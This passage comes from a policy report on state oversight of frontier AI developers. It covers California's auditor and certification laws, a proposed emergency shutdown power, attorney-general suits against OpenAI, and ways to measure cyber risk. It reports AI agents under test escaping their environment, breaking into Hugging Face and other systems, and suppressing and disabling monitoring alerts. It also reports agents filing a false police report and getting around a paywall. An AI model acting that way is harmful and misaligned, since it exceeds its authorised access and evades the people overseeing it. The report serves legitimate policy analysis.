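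The tests don't show how often the model could get into a county's network from outside, whether ordinary monitoring would catch it in time, whether the county's own software contains the kinds of flaws the model finds, or when criminals will have a model this good. A county that runs a water plant has particular reason to want the Cooling Tower test repeated with working alarms and an operator on duty.

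### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers the certification of organisations that are good at assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 covers the registration and conduct of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which also wrote the November report, runs both schemes.

SB 813 calls a certified body an independent verification organization (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, the certification criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing a body that misrepresents its work or loses its independence. The deadline covers only these rules, so the first certification could come later. Newsom's September order told the agency to speed up both laws, but Random Length News gives no new dates.

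Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks competently, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency weighs these criteria, so their effect depends largely on how strictly it writes the final rules. It should also make clear that the criteria's reference to a model "in operation" includes models in internal tests, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test.

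The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These engineers are well placed to spot a test that is too easy, but their companies may also benefit from easy tests, so the safety experts need enough seats in the groups to object.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. Developers don't have to hire a certified body to build or release a model. One earlier draft would have given a developer a complete defence against lawsuits over harm if its model was certified, and a later one would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Removing the provisions was probably right, because a company with legal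 immunity at stake would have had an even stronger motive to find a lenient certifier. But it also leaves developers with little reason to apply for certification, apart from reputation.

AB 1405 has stricter rules for a narrower activity. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model hacks, like the UK institute's, might not be a covered audit.

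Registered auditors have to follow these rules, as set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- They can't audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- They can't assign a person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months.
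- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.

An earlier version of the last rule banned auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could start work there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants satisfy all of these rules by following their profession's standards instead.

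Each audit report must describe what the auditor examined, the results, how to fix any deficiencies, and the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. A CISO who is offered an audit as proof of safety should first ask for the part on limits.

The law requires the auditor to give this report to the audited company, not to the state. The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor, and auditors must keep their records for ten years. Certified bodies under SB 813 report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on their methods, governance and funding. California could therefore have a complete list of qualified auditors in 2029 without knowing what any of them found.

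California has twice considered stronger checks. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026 and let the attorney general see the unredacted audit reports, according to LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

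### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further by requiring the developers covered by SB 315 to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Officials elsewhere may also benefit, because they can ask a developer for its Illinois audit before buying its products.

Yearly audits are slow compared with the pace of model releases. An audit of Mythos Preview finished in May 2026 would have been out of date in June, when Anthropic replaced the model. Audits work better for things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety plan, keeps proper logs, and investigates when an agent does something odd. To assess a new model's hacking ability, a state needs a test done close to the model's release.

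Illinois could also have trouble finding auditors. Its first audits are due a year before California's registry opens, so it can't count on having a list of auditors that another state has already checked.

### What the November report would change

The proposals in the report that Newsom released in November would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would undergo independent testing during training and development and after release, according to the Governor of California. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and carry out continuing assessments.

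UA.News reports that these organisations would get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their findings without redactions. This is the most important proposal in the report for a state that wants to check a developer's account, because a summary edited by the company can leave out the failure a defender needs to know about. The proposal would solve the problem METR had with o3 and close the gap in both September laws.

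Unredacted findings would also be very attractive to attackers, because they might describe how to get around a model's safeguards. The legislature would need to exempt the findings from records requests, as it did for incident reports, and the agency would need somewhere secure to keep them. The state would also need a few people who can understand a 200-page technical report, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company to explain it.

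According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state license verifiers, revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical ability, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers choose. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Audits are an odd thing to tax, because the surcharge would raise the price of checks the state wants more of, and a developer could reduce the charge by buying a smaller audit unless the state fixed the scope.

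Newsom's September order had also raised the option of placing a designated verification organisation inside each developer's laboratory. Staff on site would see problems that a visitor misses, but daily contact with the people they were checking could make them less independent.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

*'Evaluators' are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them.

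Even without any threat from the developer, an evaluator who expects to need early access to next year's model may describe this year's problem as "a limitation" instead of "a failure", or agree to postpone a test. A rule against payment for results would not cover this. To METR's credit, a member of its staff acknowledged this risk in public, and his testimony is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion. It doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

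An honest evaluator can still have ties to a developer, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A non-profit might struggle to pay for that much model use itself. The choice of model is also a technical concern, because related models may overlook the same things.

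If the state chose the evaluator, a developer could no longer punish a critical report by hiring someone else next time. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that this helps. Factories there used to pick and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to about half of a group of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some readings taken again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

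The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the rechecks together, so changing the assignment alone might achieve less. Rechecking a frontier model is also much harder than rechecking a chimney, because experts disagree about what to measure and the company may have changed the model before the recheck.

State assignment of evaluators would leave several of the pressures in place. If the developer still decides what the evaluator can see, the evaluator still needs its goodwill. Evaluators such as METR also do voluntary research with the same companies and would want to protect that work. Their staff may hope for jobs at laboratories that pay far more. Few organisations can do this kind of testing, so a state with four developers and three qualified evaluators would have little choice about whom to assign.

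Having the state assign evaluators would also create pressure on them to please the state. A governor may not welcome a damning report just after announcing a partnership with the developer, or a reassuring one while campaigning against AI companies. An agency would reduce this risk by picking evaluators at random from a qualified list.

State assignment would remove the most direct cause of the pressure Saurous described, but some pressure would remain. It would work best if the law also guaranteed evaluators access to the model, required that they be paid from a common fund that covers computing costs, and required a second team to repeat a few tests each year. Extending the employment ban to a year after the audit, as the earlier version of AB 1405 did, would also help. If California can adopt only one of these measures at first, it should guarantee access, because an evaluator the state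 has chosen can't report on a model it hasn't been allowed to examine properly.

### Expert panels

A state that can't wait until 2028 can ask a few specialists to read the evidence. California has done this twice for policy advice. Newsom formed the first group in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047. In March 2025 it published a draft calling for independent outside evaluation of advanced models, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). More than a dozen outsiders, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed the draft before the final version came out that June, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Gillian Hadfield also reviewed it and was later one of the four experts who advised on the November 2026 report, which the state finished in two months.

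A panel costs far less than a permanent scheme. The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A handful of academics working for two months should cost a small fraction of that, and a smaller state could borrow them from its own universities.

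Both California panels advised on what the law should be. Neither had to check a particular company's claim, but the same method would suit that job. Before a CISO acts on a developer's warning, three specialists could spend a week comparing the developer's system card with outside tests, then write two pages on which claims have independent support. For Mythos Preview, they would have found the UK institute's results in April and could have told counties that there was good evidence of danger to weakly defended networks, but that the danger to others was uncertain. That would have been more useful than a bulletin that relied mainly on Anthropic's description.

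Panels can't test a model, demand documents or make anyone follow their advice. The first panel recommended outside evaluation in June 2025, but SB 53 no longer had an audit requirement when Newsom signed it that September. Panel members may also have consulting contracts or research grants from the companies, or former students who work there, so the state should publish members' interests along with the panel's conclusions. Panels should also list the evidence they requested but did not get, so that legislators can see what a future law should require companies to hand over.

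## Using legal powers when cooperation fails

When a developer declines a briefing, ignores questions or leaves an incident out of its public reports, a state has to decide whether to use its legal powers, most of which are much older than AI. From mildest to strongest, it can press the companies it supervises to protect themselves, attach conditions to an approval the developer needs, demand documents, or sue. California is also considering a power to shut down dangerous models.

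So far states have used their stronger legal powers mainly against OpenAI. The company has admitted to California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, about three times the number it had made public. No court has yet ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models. The threat of lawsuits may also make developers more guarded in ordinary meetings.

### Supervising the companies that use AI

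The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks, insurers and money transmitters. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires them to assess their risks and protect their systems. On 21 May 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, DFS published two letters to these firms.

In one letter, DFS warned that frontier models make it faster and easier to find and exploit software flaws. It urged firms to prepare for such models becoming more widely available by updating their risk assessments and considering whether to replace outdated systems, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* explains that firms should also check whether their Part 500 programmes are still adequate.

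The other letter covered any period of heightened threat, including a geopolitical crisis. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* describes three groups of measures: giving attackers fewer ways in, detecting attacks sooner, and recovering from them better. Hoodline (2026) reported that DFS left each firm to decide which measures made sense for it.

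Neither letter created a new legal duty. But DFS examines these firms, and Greenberg Traurig advised clients that the letters preview what examiners will expect. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NY DFS AI Cybersecurity Advisories*, relaying another law firm's analysis, reports that in past Part 500 settlements DFS has cited failures to follow its advisory letters. A bank that ignored the May letters and then suffered a break-in would be in a weak position with DFS.

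This kind of supervision doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation, so other regulators could copy it. A state utility commission could send a similar letter to the power and water companies it oversees. But the regulator learns nothing directly about a developer's next model. DFS can't question Anthropic by examining a bank, though the bank can ask its AI supplier for information.

New York will have a more direct route from January 2027, when the amended RAISE Act will let the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) write and enforce rules for large frontier developers' risk programmes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*, 2026). DFS will then oversee both the developers and many of the firms that have to defend themselves against the developers' models. If a developer says it warned its customers about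 a flaw, DFS can ask the banks among them whether they got the warning.

### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

A state has more leverage when a developer needs its approval. In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The attorneys general of those states, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, could therefore complicate or possibly halt the plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

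The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already influenced OpenAI's restructuring plan. The company dropped an earlier version in May 2025 after discussions with both offices and with other non-profits, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. That September, the attorneys general met OpenAI's senior lawyers and asked for more information about its safety precautions. Their main concern then was the safety of children using ChatGPT.

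In October 2025 Jennings announced that she did not object to the revised plan, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main commitments on safety and security were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
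- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's, and can observe the corporation's board meetings.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes California's agreement with OpenAI as binding. If the company broke it, Bonta could ask a court to order compliance. Both attorneys general can also investigate a charity whose directors neglect its mission.

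These commitments mostly govern who makes decisions at OpenAI, so the company can keep them and still run a dangerous test. A committee that reviews a test environment and misses a flaw has not necessarily broken the agreement. The power to halt a release also did little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from models under test. When Bonta later sued over the attack, he did not bring a separate claim for breach of the agreement. He did name the Foundation as a defendant, and he noted in his complaint that it is responsible for reviewing safety and security practices (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). The agreement still gives the state good reason to ask what OpenAI told the committee about its tests before July.

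Few states will get a similar opportunity, because Anthropic, Google and Meta were never charities and attorneys general have no comparable say over their structure. Attorneys general also have less leverage once the state approves a plan, since the company no longer loses time or money by delaying its answers. An attorney general who expects to need information later should require regular reports to the state as a condition of approval.

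### Investigations, demands and suits

Several states took action against OpenAI in 2026, but many of the cases had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

| Date | State | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April** | Florida | Criminal investigation | A gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT |
| **1 June** | Florida | Civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Harm to users |
| **August** | Coalition of 15 states | Joint demand for transparency | The Hugging Face break-in |
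| **September** | California | Formal investigation and subpoena | The break-in and related incidents |
| **14 October** | Eight states | Separate civil suits | Harm to users |
| **16 November** | California | Civil suit | Unsafe testing and cyberattacks |

Florida opened its criminal investigation after authorities reviewed chat logs involving the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. State officials alleged that he had asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where crowds gathered, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026). The state's later civil complaint accuses OpenAI of violating Florida's consumer protection laws by misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. Attorney General James Uthmeier said the company had ignored internal and external warnings, according to AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*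 (2026).

The case matters for security because a state can use the same argument about a developer's tests. The state must show that the company told the public its tests were safe and had good reason to know they weren't, but it doesn't need a law on frontier AI. Florida also sued Altman personally, which other chief executives may consider when a governor asks to meet them.

The August demand was the main joint action on security. City & State PA (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI about the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the company had been testing it and had not put it on the market. A mistake like that in a letter accusing a company of carelessness gives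 the company's lawyers an easy point to dispute.

A joint letter costs each state very little and shows the company that it could face many lawsuits, but the company doesn't have to answer. A subpoena compels an answer, although the company can object, redact documents or reply slowly until a judge intervenes. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the attorneys general who sued in October went further, each filing in their own state's courts. A defeat in one court would not automatically end the other seven cases, but each office has to pay for its own.

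### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

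The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint has no separate claim under SB 53. The state had said the break-in did not meet that law's reporting threshold.

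The main factual allegations are:

- OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers.
- It found out about the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.
- Its agents also got into software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information.
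- Agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself.
- OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents.

California makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts the plaintiff doesn't know directly. The figure of 80 is probably among the most reliable because it came from OpenAI. But Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which is easy to misread as 80 cyberattacks, a far worse record than the complaint describes. The complaint counts losses of control, in which agents did something OpenAI had not authorised, and it describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders, as Rijo points out.

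The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants the company to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. It could instead count each misleading statement, or each customer who received one, and a million violations by each entity would bring the total to $5 billion.

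A court order on testing could do more for security than either sum. A judge could require, for example, that a person monitor every agent in real time or that test machines have no route to the internet, and could punish the company for disobeying. But judges don't usually know how to design a secure test environment, so the state would need experts to help write the order and check that OpenAI follows it.

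OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour in its models. As of early December 2026, no court ruling or formal answer from OpenAI appears to be public. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

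Pusateri has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar break-ins, but those failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring were accurate. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. California can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records, and NPR reports that the company has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The nuisance claim requires the state to show a wider harm, and OpenAI can reply that the July attack mainly affected one company. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, most notably against makers of lead paint, but that product was in many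 thousands of homes, so Bonta's lawyers will probably have to rely heavily on the danger of future attacks.

Four days before the state sued, advocacy groups filed a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Private plaintiffs under this law have to show they lost money or property, but an attorney general doesn't. Officials in New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Georgia could consider similar claims under their own states' laws.

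### An emergency shutdown power

The November report to Governor Newsom proposed letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of an AI system they considered dangerous, a power no state has yet used against a frontier developer. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

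The power is narrower than its popular name, "kill switch", suggests, because it applies only after a company refuses to act. It probably would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible and so could not have refused to stop them. An order would be more useful against a company that knows an agent has escaped but keeps the test running because it disagrees about the danger. The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown could help in both cases, if the developer notices the problem.

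An emergency order would be useful only if it took effect before a judge could hear both sides. American courts sometimes allow this. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago law that let inspectors seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A mistaken shutdown could do much more damage than wrongly destroying food, so a California statute should let the company go before a judge within a day or two. The order should expire unless the judge extends it.

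The statute should also limit officials to the least restrictive measure that would contain the danger. They could first order the developer to cut an agent's internet access, and then to end the test or withdraw one feature. They should order the whole model shut down only if none of these would work, because hospitals and the state's own security staff may depend on it. The federal suspension of Fable 5 in June showed how quickly a targeted restriction can cut off every user.

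These rules will not bind developers until the legislature passes them. A bill would have to name the official who decides, define "dangerous system" and "refusal", set the standard of evidence, and provide for court review and penalties. The state would also need specialists available at night who can tell a real emergency from a false alarm. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's work on subjects such as independent evaluation, which developers can accept more easily than shutdown orders.

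Even with a good statute, California could stop only the copies of a model that somebody within its legal reach controls.

| Where the model runs | Could a California order stop it? |
|---|---|
| **The developer's computers in another state** | Probably, if the developer is based in California, because its staff can turn the model off remotely |
| **A cloud company's data centre** | Probably, if the developer or the cloud company can withdraw the model |
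| **A federal agency's own system** | Doubtful, because states generally can't control federal operations |
| **A foreign company's servers** | Only if the company has enough business or property in California for a court to act against it |
| **Machines holding published or stolen weights** | No, because nobody can recall every copy |

The first two rows cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so using the power could have effects well beyond California. It would also invite a constitutional challenge from companies arguing that California was regulating business outside its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. That law governed sales inside California, whereas an order to turn off a model for customers in Ohio would go further. Limiting the order to Californian users would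 be legally safer, but a dangerous agent could keep running elsewhere and attack Californian systems.

### Whether lawsuits make developers less candid

Much of California's case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company gave Bonta's office the figure of 80. In October it reported that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. AP reports that Bonta cited both publications in the suit. Another developer might reasonably conclude that publishing less would reduce its legal risk.

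California also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also left detailed questions unanswered, according to Bonta's office. If this is accurate, the subpoenas mostly produced the least a lawyer would hand over. But this is California's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

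Legal pressure also appears to have led OpenAI to disclose more. The company reported three times as many losses of control to the attorney general as it had to the public, and nothing suggests that it would have volunteered the larger number. It also kept publishing under that pressure. On 16 September, after the 15-state demand and the start of California's investigation, it introduced a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It published unflattering reports in October and November, after the subpoena.

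Legal pressure may not have been the main reason for this openness. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company that expects outsiders to discover a break-in has good reason to announce it first, whether or not an attorney general is involved. OpenAI was also facing pressure from Congress and the press, so its behaviour over a few months can't show the effect of a lawsuit alone. No public record shows whether any developer became more guarded with state CISOs after November.

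Threatening to sue will most likely make companies volunteer less in meetings, because an admission can help a state prove its case. It will probably also make them check more carefully that what they say is true, because a false reassurance can itself be a violation. The threat is therefore more useful for testing a definite claim, such as "we monitor every agent", than for getting an engineer to speculate about what the next model might do.

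American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which can't punish them, instead of to the regulator. The regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A state could copy this by having its CISO's office receive technical warnings and its attorney general handle investigations. The federal information-sharing act, while it remains in force, already restricts how states may use some of those warnings against a company.

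A CISO can't promise more than the law allows and usually can't bind the attorney general. If a developer wants protection for a particular conversation, the attorney general could agree in writing not to use the developer's statements as evidence unless they turn out to be false. The state should keep the right to pursue the same facts through other sources, because otherwise a company could shield an incident by mentioning it. Employees are one such source. NPR reports that California's complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

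## Judging whether engagement reduces risk

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that states' dealings with AI developers, such as briefings, credits and subpoenas, have reduced any state's cyber risk. There is also little evidence that they haven't, since most of this contact began after April 2026 and few states seem to be collecting the figures needed to measure its effect.

### Four levels of result

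The results of engagement can be judged at four levels: activity, information gained, action taken and outcome. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

| Level | Measure | Where the data would come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Meetings held, credits granted, staff trained | Calendars, invoices, the developer's usage reports | Both sides can increase it without learning or fixing anything |
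| **Information gained** | Facts the state could not have got from the press, a supplier, MS-ISAC or a federal agency | Dated meeting notes, which someone who wasn't there checks against public sources | A fact can be true and still arrive too late to use |
| **Action taken** | Days that serious flaws stay open on systems people can reach from the internet; plans changed because of a particular fact | Patching records, staff rotas, budgets | The state might have done the same anyway, and counties with no records drop out of the average |
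| **Outcome** | Serious incidents, hours of lost public service, residents' records exposed | Incident logs, breach notices, insurance claims | Serious incidents are rare, so luck matters a lot, and better detection can raise the count |

Many published figures in this field measure activity. In 2024 MS-ISAC blocked more than 25 billion connections to malicious web addresses, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC*. One infected computer that keeps retrying can produce thousands of those blocks, and nobody knows how many of the connections would have done harm. Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, told Jenkins that potential intruders scan the state's networks more than a billion times a day. If that number doubled, Utah would know that attackers were busier, but not whether more of them were getting in.

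Flaw counts have a similar problem. Project Glasswing's 129,000 verified flaws come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But as of December, the company had not published the share that partners had fixed, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). In open-source software, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by May, or 14%, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. A patch took two weeks on average, so some of the other 455 flaws may have been disclosed too recently to be fixed, but a few maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

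How long a serious flaw stays unfixed is probably a state's best single measure of whether engagement reduces risk. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that attackers had taken a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws it studied. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that Anthropic's researchers have since shown that its models can turn some newly released patches into working attacks within hours. Anthropic was testing its own products, but the result is still a good reason for states to measure this time in days.

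The measure should include only serious flaws that an attacker could reach. Randy Rose of CIS said that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 a year later, and that attackers can't practically exploit about 90% of disclosed flaws (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). If the measure included every flaw, a team could greatly improve its average by quickly closing hundreds of harmless ones while a dangerous one stayed open.

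Rose and his colleagues also expect more downtime as governments install more patches. Hours of lost service should therefore count whatever the cause. A family can't apply for food benefits while the website is down, whether a rushed patch or a criminal took it down.

### A hypothetical year

The figures below are invented. They describe a state that started meeting three developers in January and joined a credit programme. A serious incident here is one that stops a public service for at least a day or exposes residents' records.

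| Level | Measure | Year before | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Meetings with developers | 0 | 12 |
| | Credits granted | $0 | $100,000 |
| | Staff trained | 0 | 140 |
| **Information** | Facts in the meeting notes | 0 | 46 |
| | Facts the state could not have got elsewhere | 0 | 6 |
| | Facts of that kind that arrived in time to use | 0 | 2 |
| **Action** | Plans changed because of those facts | 0 | 1 |
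| | Serious flaws affecting internet-facing systems | 40 | 48 |
| | Average days each flaw stayed open | 31 | 26 |
| **Outcome** | Serious incidents | 5 | 4 |
| | Hours of lost public service | 210 | 230 |

The state's risk has barely changed this year, even though the state could accurately report in a press release a dozen meetings, $100,000 in credits, 140 people trained, faster patching and a 20% fall in serious incidents.

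Patching got 16% faster, but there were 20% more flaws to patch, so the total time that flaws were open to attack rose slightly, from 1,240 flaw-days (40 flaws times 31 days) to 1,248 (48 flaws times 26 days). Without the faster patching it would have been 1,488, so the improvement helped, but the state still has to find out what caused it. Suppose agencies that used the credits and agencies that didn't both cut their average by five days. The more likely cause is then something they all share, such as a patching tool the state bought the year before.

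The fall from five serious incidents to four is almost no evidence that risk has fallen. If the underlying rate were still five a year and incidents were independent, the state would see four or fewer in about 44% of years. It would see one or fewer in only about 4% of years, so the count would have to fall to one before luck became an unlikely explanation. In practice, one gang often hits several agencies in the same week, which makes a single year's count even less reliable.

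The meetings may still have been worth holding. The one changed plan might have put staff on call for the weekend a new model came out, and if nobody attacked that weekend, the benefit wouldn't show up in the outcome rows. But the state should ask why it could have read 40 of the 46 facts or gotten them from someone else, and whether six meetings would have been enough to learn the other six.

States could learn much more by pooling their incident counts. Twenty states with five serious incidents each would have 100 a year. If that total fell to 80, the same 20% drop, chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 2% of the time. The states would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and NASCIO or the National Governors Association could do that work.

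A developer could also make its own programme easier to judge if it chose participants by lottery when more governments qualified than it had places for (Anthropic's first group had 100, according to GovTech). A year later, it could compare patching times between the governments that got in and those that didn't. Those that missed out would be no worse off than under any other way of rationing places. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced such a comparison.

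### Direct evidence

Nobody appears to have published a study, audit or careful before-and-after comparison of a state that engaged with AI developers. The claim that a state team found 40 flaws within hours comes from the seller, and it is about what the team learned, not whether risk fell. Nothing public shows what came of the Maryland dinner or the CIS pilot with OpenAI. California's incident reports won't provide the missing evidence while the law covers so few incidents.

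Anthropic has been fairly frank about its own programme, Glasswing. When it launched a broader security effort in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many flaws but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A company announcing a new programme has an obvious reason to say that work remains, but Anthropic did not need to say that Glasswing, which it had promoted heavily, had not reduced risk enough.

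New York's reported ransomware incidents fell to none in the first four months of 2026, the most encouraging outcome figure from any state. At the 2023 rate of 14 a year, the state would have expected four or five in that time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But New York began its programme of shared local defences well before Mythos. If the improvement is real, it supports buying counties proper monitoring but doesn't show whether meetings with Anthropic or OpenAI reduce risk.

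That leaves research on similar arrangements. None of it matches a state dealing with a handful of AI companies.

### Whether AI companies kept earlier promises

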